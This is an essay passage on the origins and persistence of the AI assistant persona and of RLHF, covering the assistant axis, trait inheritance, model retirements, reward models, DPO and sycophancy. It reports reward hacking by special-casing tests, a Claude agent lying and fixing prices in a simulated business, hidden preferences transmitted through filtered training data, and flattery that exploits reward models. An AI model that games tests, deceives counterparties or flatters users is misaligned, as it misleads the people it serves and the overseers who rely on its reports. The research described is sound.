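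They told each model to play 275 characters, from editor and consultant to jester and ghost, with five versions of the instructions for each. Every version answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. Another model weeded out the answers that were not in character. For the rest, the researchers recorded the activations, which are the numbers that the network computes internally as it writes, and averaged them. Each character thus became a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They made one more point from the model's answers as its ordinary self. The assistant axis is the difference between the two averages:

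assistant axis = average activations of the ordinary assistant − average activations of the role-played characters

The researchers also separately computed the direction along which the characters differ most. In all three models, this direction ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures to reviewers, consultants and analysts, and lay close to the assistant axis. The ordinary assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The main difference between characters inside these models is therefore how assistant-like they are.

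To test whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from post-trained models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. A base model has no assistant to question, so they had the models complete openings such as "My job is to", 400 times at each steering strength. When steered towards the assistant end, the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, described themselves more often as friendly or kind, and wrote less often about a spiritual purpose.

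This suggests that post-training builds the assistant mainly out of helpful human types and later adds the fact that it is an AI. The test is indirect, because the researchers found the direction in finished models before trying it in base models. In a further check on Gemma, they computed the main directions in the base model and got nearly the same ones, but the base model was reading answers that the finished model had written. Both base models date from 2024, when the web already contained plenty of ChatGPT's writing. Still, the human jobs these models wrote about were in books long before 2022. If the assistant gets its general manner from therapists and consultants, a different first chatbot would probably have had a similar one, and the accidents of 2021 and 2022 affected only the finer details.

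### From conversation to action

Much safety training teaches a model how to answer a person. An agent needs the same restraint when it is using a command line and nobody is reading its output.

Some evidence on this is mildly encouraging. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas and tracked the models' positions along the assistant axis. Helping with code and writing kept all three models near the assistant end, while conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the AI's own nature moved them away from it. Models that had moved further away were more likely to go along with a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Agents mostly do bounded technical work, the kind that kept these models near the assistant end, but the models in this study only talked about code and had no tools.

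At least some refusals also persist outside the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon, without any dialogue markers. Claude changed the subject every time, whereas a pure text predictor would have continued the instructions.

Everyday honesty seems less dependable. Marks and colleagues give the example of an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, that fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations when it had to run a simulated business for maximum profit. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a similar lack of settled habits. A Claude model running a vending machine might give an absurdly generous deal to a customer who asks nicely, or might drive an extremely hard bargain. The essay attributes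 this to how little contact models have had so far, as agents, with people other than those they work for.

These incidents provide little evidence of how common such behavior is. To measure how well safety training carries over from chat to tool use, researchers would need to give a model the same harmful aim as a chat question and as a task to complete with tools, then compare how often it refuses. They would also need to test tasks that look harmless at the start. Nobody asked Claude to fix prices, and a model that reliably refuses bad requests may still fail to notice a bad step in the middle of an acceptable task.

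Forethought calls such unsettled areas "wet cement". The conventions that agents first adopt towards strangers could be harder to change than the rules about what a chatbot refuses, because social norms can be harder to break than habits of using an interface. These conventions are still unsettled, as the typewriter market was before one keyboard became standard, and early choices matter most at this stage.

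### What one model passes to the next

Companies present their rules for model behaviour as provisional. OpenAI writes its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, for models up to three months ahead. Forethought argues that today's behaviour may still carry over to much more powerful systems, for reasons involving training data, institutions, users and developers, and public norms.

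Training data can pass a model's attitudes on to later models without anybody deciding that it should. Companies have their models work through problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that led to correct results and train later models on it. They select this reasoning for correctness, but two experiments suggest that the earlier model's attitudes carry over too.

The first, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), concerns reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that came with tests, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one, and 28 percent of its answers did so. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, filtered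 out the dishonest ones and checked the rest by hand for any the filter had missed, which left 146 examples. They then removed the instruction to cheat and trained the same model on the honest solutions and the reasoning behind them. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before training.

The reasoning is the likely cause. Half of the examples mentioned the tests and about a third included an intention to pass them, even though the solution that followed was honest. When the researchers kept the instruction in place during training, cheating went down. The data also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 already cheated a lot, and the training reduced this, but by less than the ordinary version did. According to the post, this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

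In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran the second experiment, on attitudes. They told a teacher model to be fond of a subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and had it write brief answers to everyday requests. They removed answers that mentioned the subject or that another model judged favourable to it, and trained student models on the rest. Then they asked each student about its favourites in fifty ways. GPT-4.1, trained on text from Google's Gemma 3, named Catholicism 64 percent of the time and Reagan 80 percent. When a model told exactly what to look for filtered the text again, the figures were 66 percent for Catholicism and 64 percent for Reagan. Students whose teacher had no such instruction hardly ever gave these answers.

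In both experiments, researchers told the teacher to cheat or to hold an opinion, and all the training data came from that teacher. Real training mixtures are more varied. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depends on the share of such text in the data, so diluting it should weaken the effect.

Other routes for passing on a trait look weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million sequences of numbers. A Qwen student trained on these sequences then named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, compared with none in 1,000 before training. So numbers pass on a trait mainly between closely related models, while ordinary language also passes it on to less related ones. An AI judge can also pass on a trait through the scores it gives during reinforcement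 learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this in 18 of 48 combinations of models, traits and methods, but the effects were small. On the paper's scale, a score of 0.035 means the relative likelihood of two animal names differs by about 7 percent between two training runs.

Developers may also be able to find what their filters miss. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), someone can discover the subject of a hidden preference from simple numerical representations of the text alone, even without knowing what to look for.

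Forethought itself expects companies to overcome inheritance fairly easily where the behaviour is specific and easy to notice, such as apologising too much, because they can write training data that teaches the opposite. General attitudes, and goals that show up only across many situations, could be much harder to change quickly. This fits the experiment on attitudes, in which a model told exactly what to look for flagged less than 6 percent of the examples.

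### Companies, customers and the public

Inside a company, a set of rules becomes hard to rewrite because lawyers, engineers and executives have all agreed to it, the training process may depend on it, and people take pride in it. Billions of conversations have also shown where the current rules fail, and replacing them would introduce failures nobody has found yet. Forethought worries most about a period in which AI systems improve one another within weeks. Managers with too many urgent decisions might reuse the last model's rules for each new one, leaving a system far more capable than any person with rules written for a modest assistant. The essay proposes writing alternative rules, and the training data for them, before anyone needs them.

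Forethought suggested, as an example, that OpenAI might find it hard to move from detailed rules towards a description of character. In October 2026 OpenAI moved roughly in that direction when it reorganised its Model Spec around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had described the document that March as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, so institutional inertia did not prevent a substantial rewrite. The new document does not prove that the models behave differently, though, and it still describes an assistant that serves people within limits set by its maker.

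Users get attached to what they know, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back within 24 hours after many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model again, and explained that some of those customers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and some had simply preferred GPT-4o. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day. Critics had faulted a version of it for agreeing with people too readily, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

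The protests were still going on in October 2026, when a Chinese news report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's parameters so that others could run it. The supporter complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to keep but too valuable to give away. In November, Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) covered similar complaints about the retirement of that much newer model.

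The customers kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. They wanted one chat assistant instead of another, so the episode shows attachment to a personality and is little evidence about the format. The complaints over GPT-5.6 suggest that people can form a new attachment within months.

Outside developers have a more practical reason to resist change. Their programs call a model automatically and rely on its behaviour, including its refusals. A company whose software relies on the model to refuse blatantly harmful requests would have to add its own filter before switching to one that doesn't. Forethought compares this to technical standards such as the codes that web servers return, which are hard to change because so much other software depends on them. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company kept GPT-4o available to developers after removing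 it from ChatGPT. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the end of that access, eleven months after chat users lost theirs.

Public expectations can also keep a behaviour in place. If everyone knows that chatbots treat politicians impartially, a government that demands a loyal one will attract attention. Forethought thinks this mostly protects behaviour that people have good reason to want. This effect would be stronger if a few companies made all the leading models, and weaker if many companies made models that behaved differently.

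### Habit and increasing returns

The four kinds of inertia Forethought describes all slow change, but only some of them are increasing returns in Arthur's sense. A person who misses GPT-4o gives nobody else a reason to choose it, and a company's pride in its rules does not attract other companies to them. Both make switching harder only for those who have already chosen.

The dialogue template comes closer to Arthur's model. Each program built for user and assistant turns makes it more convenient for the next developer to supply a model that uses that format. Each published conversation also adds to the text from which the next base model learns what an AI assistant is, so a new developer gets part of the character without having to train it. Public norms work similarly once several companies follow them, because a company that departs from them then stands out more.

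The advantage from shared software is probably modest, since a short program can convert one company's markers into another's. The template has also lasted partly because it is easy to extend. Developers fitted tools into it by adding another kind of turn, without abandoning anything, which took less effort than typists need to learn a second keyboard.

The assistant's character is harder to classify. If its helpful manner comes from human professions, merit and the older written record explain much of its persistence, and a new entrant would choose something like it even if no one else had. Self-reinforcement is more plausible for traits specific to AI, such as an assistant's beliefs about its own nature, because much of the material for them comes from earlier chatbots and writing about them. The clearest evidence of lock-in would be a developer who wanted to build agents on another format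 but gave up because the data and software were all designed for dialogue. Neither Forethought nor Marks and colleagues describe such a case.

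## How did human comparisons become the standard training signal?

A dialogue template marks whose turn it is to write, but training also requires some indication of which replies are good. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a condolence letter is tactful or a summary is fair. But most people can tell a good summary from a bad one, even if they would struggle to write a good one, and RLHF relies on this ability by asking raters to compare answers.

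### Turning choices into scores

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure in the form that became standard. Developers start with a language model that has had supervised fine-tuning, collect human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and then train the language model against the reward model. They can repeat the last three steps.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A is "six minutes for a soft yolk", and answer B is a short history of the egg. The rater chooses A. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to produce a single number instead of the next token. It reads the request together with each answer and gives each answer a score, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a probability:

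P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50 percent. If A leads by 1, it gives 73 percent, and if A leads by 3, it gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model starts by scoring A at 1 and B at 1.5. It gives A a 38 percent chance of winning, and the loss is 0.97. After many comparisons it scores A at 2 and B at 1, so A's chance is 73 percent and the loss is 0.31. If 27 raters in 100 would pick the history of the egg, training will not widen the gap further, because the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual share.

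Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer this answer to the others, which may all be bad.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts instead of copying an example. OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO, which Schulman had helped to invent before he led the work on ChatGPT. Training tries to make this quantity as high as possible on average:

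r(answer) − β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

p_new is the probability the model now gives the answer, and p_start is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. The average of that logarithm over the model's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they are identical.

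Developers need the penalty because reward models make mistakes. Suppose the language model can give only three answers, and the third, C, praises the user's question and then gives the wrong cooking time. Raters would dislike C, but the reward model was trained on few answers like it and scores it highest.

| Answer | Score | Before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
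| A: correct time | 2 | 40% | 47% | 3% |
| B: history of the egg | 1 | 50% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| C: praise and a wrong time | 3 | 10% | 32% | 97% |

The last two columns come from multiplying each starting probability by e^(score/β), then scaling the results to add up to 100 percent. With β at 1, C becomes more common but A still leads. With β at 0.2, the model gives C almost every time, because the penalty is too weak to stop it from exploiting the reward model's mistake. A very heavy penalty would prevent that, but it would also keep the model from learning much.

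### From simulated robots to conversation

This approach had its first well-known success outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to move and software agents to play Atari games without seeing the score. People without special expertise compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the agents learned from a reward fitted to those choices. People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach an agent a complicated new behaviour.

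The low cost was the important result. Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, then worked at OpenAI and had been writing about the idea since 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He had considered simulating the feedback with a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

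Christiano wanted to move to language straight away. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype at OpenAI using an older kind of neural network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined the company at about the same time and started a larger team in 2018. The team did not finish its first project until 2019, partly because it had to build the software for training large language models while colleagues were still making GPT-2.

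*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported results on four tasks. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for the two style tasks, which were continuing a text in a positive tone and continuing it with vivid physical description. The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and news articles. With 60,000 comparisons, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source and skip the irrelevant opening. The raters liked these summaries very much, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb that the models had learned to satisfy.

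For the 2020 summarisation paper, the team focused on Reddit posts and collected comparisons in large batches. Raters compared summaries from several sources, including the model in training, the model it started from, and the people who wrote the posts. They preferred the RLHF models' summaries to the human-written ones and to those of much larger models that learned only by imitation. According to Christiano, who led the team after Irving left for DeepMind, the method now seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team began that work, which Ryan Lowe came to lead.

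InstructGPT extended RLHF from one task to almost anything a customer might type. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, many of the requests in its training data came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations (example answers written by people). Customers were therefore already using a working alternative to RLHF.

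Anthropic's 2022 assistant extended the method to open-ended conversation. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, explains that the company collected two separate sets of comparisons. In one, workers picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmless reply. Anthropic could then train some models on helpfulness alone and others on both.

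Anthropic also repeated the whole cycle about once a week with fresh comparisons, so that raters kept judging replies typical of the current model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this training improved results on almost all the language benchmarks Anthropic tried and did not interfere with special skills such as programming. The paper also found that the reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which the penalty controls, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times as much divergence.

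### Would good examples have been enough?

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano published his retrospective to answer critics in the AI safety community who thought RLHF had made AI systems more profitable and so had hastened the arrival of dangerous ones. He replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation worked nearly as well and that developers had other crude fixes for most of the obvious problems.

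Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed an obstacle to selling language models. Companies had struggled to keep earlier chatbots from saying controversial things, and comparisons gave them a flexible way to control this. He thought getting the same control by writing example dialogues would have been much more painful.

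Christiano pointed out that ChatGPT had a better underlying model than GPT-3, and that OpenAI had made it a conversational assistant that anybody could use. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues. He argued that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, sided with Habryka three years later in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). He gives two pieces of evidence that RLHF was much better than imitation, but both are weaker than they look.

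Raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to one more than a hundred times its size. Ngo writes that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result would show that adding RLHF to imitation improved a model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But OpenAI's paper states that the two models "differ only by the fact that InstructGPT is fine-tuned on our human data". The larger model was therefore ordinary GPT-3. The smaller one had learned from demonstrations as well as comparisons, so the result shows their combined effect but not how much of the improvement came from the comparisons.

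Even the combined figure may be too high. Beth Barnes, a researcher who tests AI systems, told Ngo that the model had probably overfitted, meaning training had tuned it too closely to the tastes of OpenAI's raters. Ngo wrote in the essay that this did not change the point much, but he conceded in the comments that it could plausibly reduce the hundredfold figure a lot.

Ngo also cites Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, Sydney, as evidence, and states as fact that it had no RLHF. Habryka had made the same argument in 2023, but he attributed the claim to guesses by the writer Gwern and made his conclusion conditional on those guesses being right. Another participant noticed that Sydney often repeated itself. Two earlier models without RLHF, one from OpenAI and Google's LaMDA, did not have this problem, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Erratic behaviour is also poor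 evidence that a developer left out RLHF, since the unhinged early versions of GPT-4 came from OpenAI's main reinforcement-learning effort.

The 2020 paper on summaries is better evidence for Habryka's view, because it compared RLHF directly with imitation on the same task, and RLHF did better even against much larger models. But it covers only one task, and people might judge a chatbot differently from a summary. Two models that OpenAI sold in 2022 are closer to ChatGPT. Participants in the 2023 discussion, citing OpenAI's documentation, explained that text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate model outputs that human reviewers rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

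Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the second model was a real but modest improvement. One person who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a large improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. When ChatGPT came out, another person found it far better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. None of these were controlled experiments, since the jump from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 included a better base model as well as new training, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two later models.

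Comparing those two models also tests a different claim from Christiano's original one. His alternative to RLHF was training on good dialogues, which could mean dialogues that people wrote from scratch. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by having people judge the model's own outputs and then training on the best ones. Some participants argued that this was a kind of reinforcement learning, while others reserved the term for methods that work out which steps led to a good result.

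Schulman's experience suggests that the difference matters. He told Patel that an outside developer could have come close to ChatGPT, but not with a single round of training on human-written data, because it is hard to fit a model perfectly to such data, even when the data is good. The developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, which "looks a bit more like RL". So pure imitation was probably a weaker option than Christiano suggested. But a developer could get most of the benefit without a reward model or PPO, as long as people kept judging or correcting the model's answers.

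"Nearly as well" could refer to typical answers or to the worst ones. One participant in the 2023 discussion guessed that RLHF improves the good answers only modestly and has a bigger effect on how often the model gives a bad one. This is plausible because an example answer shows the model something to do, while a comparison also pushes it away from an answer it might otherwise have given. A company worried about embarrassing headlines may care more about the worst answer in ten thousand than about the average one. The modest gap in typical quality would then be compatible with Habryka's claim that RLHF removed a commercial obstacle, but nobody in the exchange had measurements of rare failures to settle the question.

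### Would somebody else have built it?

Christiano also argued that RLHF would have been developed without his team. They did it before it was commercially important, he wrote, and others would have done it once it was. He thought the most likely person was Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 and would have done RLHF or something equally good. Schulman later confirmed when he made that turn, telling Patel that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him and that he and his team changed direction after GPT-3.

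Habryka was not impressed by this example because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. He would have been more persuaded by RLHF teams at organisations without close ties to Christiano. In his view, Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on advancing AI that had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he didn't count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which makes the absence of other teams more striking.

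He also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano used to argue from market efficiency. If the lack of RLHF were holding back sales, people who wanted to sell AI would already have been working on it. They weren't, so it probably wasn't holding back sales. This reasoning works well in a crowded market, but less well for a method that most researchers had dismissed as impractical until a few years earlier and that required a team with its own raters and access to very large models.

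The two men disagreed less about the consequences than the tone of their exchange suggests. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano found the $10 billion implausible until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI investment, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. That made it an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano said he could probably accept. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses are intuitions about the effect of ChatGPT's release, not estimates of when another team would have built RLHF.

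Habryka was asking for an independent team, and he had overlooked DeepMind, which had trained its dialogue agent Sparrow with RLHF. But Ngo's history shows that DeepMind's team was not independent of OpenAI, because Irving, who had led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language, moved to DeepMind and led Sparrow there. Before he came, the most senior people at DeepMind had paid little attention to language models, because they thought an AI would need something like a body in a virtual world to become generally intelligent. Irving persuaded colleagues that language was enough, and he started the Gopher project with Jack Rae in 2020.

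DeepMind also had links to RLHF from before Irving's move. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg co-wrote the 2017 paper with the OpenAI researchers while working at DeepMind. Ngo joined Leike and Martic there in 2019 on a project to train characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions, part of a line of work that used imitation and RLHF. Leike then moved to OpenAI, where he took over Christiano's team in 2021. Amodei, who had steered the 2017 project towards real human feedback and co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers, left OpenAI to lead Anthropic. So people from the original project, or from its first extension to language, held important positions at all three laboratories that published RLHF-trained assistants in 2022.

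Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thought Sparrow's training wouldn't work "because just using RL seemed too easy", according to a remark that Ngo quotes. Without Irving's team, DeepMind might well have tried something else first. One researcher changed employers and a second large laboratory adopted the method, which is the kind of small event that Arthur's model describes.

Ngo is mainly interested in these people's motives. In his account, researchers who worried about advanced AI reasoned so loosely that almost any contribution to AI could count as safety work. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people, using methods such as debate between AIs, but he sees little difference between the RLHF papers and what a far-sighted person trying to build the most capable AI would have done. Similar reasoning encouraged researchers to build larger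 models. Irving told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that his team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions, and then decided to make the models stronger. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Christiano, however, told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

The same thing happened with WebGPT, the browsing project from which ChatGPT grew. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. A commenter who was then on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team supported Ngo's recollection and said he had argued against the reasoning when he heard it.

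Ngo's strongest point about contingency is that safety-minded researchers at different laboratories could all justify working on RLHF by assuming that somebody else would do it anyway. For people at OpenAI, the most likely alternatives were researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic, who could reason the same way. If all of them had held back, the work might not have been done for some time. This does not refute Christiano, who expected companies to adopt RLHF once it became profitable, whatever safety researchers did. But the number of laboratories that used RLHF in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how inevitable it was.

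Ngo's claims about motives need more caution than his facts about who worked where. He originally cited Amodei's willingness to publish an influential paper on how language models improve with size as a sign that Amodei would not hold back research that sped up AI. He had inferred this motive from Amodei's position as senior author, and he withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months.

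Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising advanced AI, defended starting with RLHF, arguing that researchers needed a simple method for comparison. If they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the debate helped or the model had simply benefited from the human judgments that came with it. Marks said he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano. He agreed that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable, but he thought this was almost unavoidable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. He asked Ngo for a more careful account of the benefits.

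If Marks is right about the faults, companies had a strong reason to look for something like RLHF regardless of who worked there. Ngo's remark about the far-sighted builder of capable AI supports the same conclusion, because commercial pressure would eventually have favoured a method that such a person would have chosen. Ngo also rejects Hao's view that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because computing power was becoming cheaper for everyone.

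Google's LaMDA gives some idea of what a laboratory did without a team from this circle. Google trained it without RLHF, but not by imitation alone. Crowdworkers labelled the model's replies for qualities such as safety and good sense, and Google used the labels to train the system to score its own candidate replies. The system then discarded replies that scored badly on safety and chose among the rest. Google had therefore arrived at two of the three steps in RLHF, collecting human judgments of the model's output and learning to predict them. It used the predictions to select finished replies rather than as a reward in reinforcement learning. The example is imperfect because Google and DeepMind shared a parent company and everyone could read the 2017 paper.

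The people who first built RLHF probably determined when it arrived and much of its technical form. Most researchers had considered the method impractical, but it was ready for products by 2020, largely because a few people at OpenAI had a reason unrelated to products to work on it. Without them, developers would probably have spent longer filtering replies, or training on the ones that people rated best. Christiano thought that if the field had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that these cruder methods worked just as well. They also depend on people judging a model's writing, so the use of human judgment looks much less accidental than the use of reinforcement learning.

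## How much of preference training remains, and what does it cost?

Since 2022, developers have found ways to do without each part of RLHF: the human raters, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They often kept using the old parts too, so a company may now train one model with several kinds of training signal.

### AI raters

Human raters were the first part of preference training to have a substitute. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method of 2022, people write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model applies them. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers then teaches the model to give such answers straight away. After that, a model compares pairs of answers, and its choices are used to train a reward model, just as human choices would be. Anthropic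 used AI comparisons for harmlessness and kept human ones for helpfulness.

*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can act as a rater. The developer gives it instructions, perhaps some examples, and two summaries of a text, and ends the prompt with "Preferred Summary=". What the model writes next is taken as its choice. The paper cites an estimate that this costs about a tenth as much as paying people.

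They also object to Anthropic's prompt, which asked for the less harmful of two answers, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Wisdom and politeness can conflict, and the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful. That second problem is just as serious when human raters choose between the answers.

### Training without a reward model

In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It optimises the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

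RLHF looks for the best balance between a high score r and a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact solution to this problem. In the notation used for the boiled egg, it is:

p_new(answer) = p_start(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 100 percent. Solving for the score gives:

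r(answer) = β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)) + β × ln Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels out of the difference between two scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on that difference. A developer can therefore replace the scores with the language model's own probabilities and train on the raters' choices with the same loss. In the egg example with β at 1, the probability of the correct time rose from 40 to 47 percent and that of the history of the egg fell from 50 to 21 percent. The logarithms of the two ratios of new to old probability differ by about 1, which is the gap between the answers' scores of 2 and 1.

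DPO and reinforcement learning can still give different models in practice, partly because DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones. But DPO inherits any flaws in the comparisons, because it learns only from them.

### Checkable answers and written rules

Some tasks can be trained without human preferences. A model works through a mathematics problem in a long chain of thought, a program checks the result and gives what researchers call a verifiable reward, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning on reasoning teaches models to do things like try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning, which looked like the more accidental half of RLHF, has turned out to be useful for tasks where human approval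 is unnecessary.

In late 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that applies reasoning to safety. The model first answers risky requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, and reasons about how the policy applies. A second model, which is also given the policy, grades the results. OpenAI keeps the good ones, removes the policy from their prompts and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model as the grader. OpenAI reports that it taught GPT-6 Astra the Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples of the spec's principles in use.

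Anthropic relies more on a description of character. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, which is now much longer than the 2022 list. A rule covers the cases its author thought of, but if the persona theory is right, training on a character should also affect cases nobody thought of, though a developer may find it harder to predict what the model will do.

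### What two laboratories use now

Anthropic still uses preference data. The same system card says the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form required by EU law, lists preference data for both text and images used during reinforcement learning. It also says that chats may be used for training when a user presses a feedback button or otherwise agrees.

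OpenAI's most detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the company starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with many reward signals at once. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the finished model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions from ChatGPT and Codex, text generated by other models, and examples of office work that experienced professionals helped to create. It doesn't mention preference data, but the summary form has no question about it, so the omission is little evidence that OpenAI didn't use any.

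At both companies, then, human approval has gone from being the main training signal to one of several. Neither company's summary gives the proportions.

### When users like the wrong thing

The best-known drawback of training on approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong. The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

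The update combined several changes that had looked good separately, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers.

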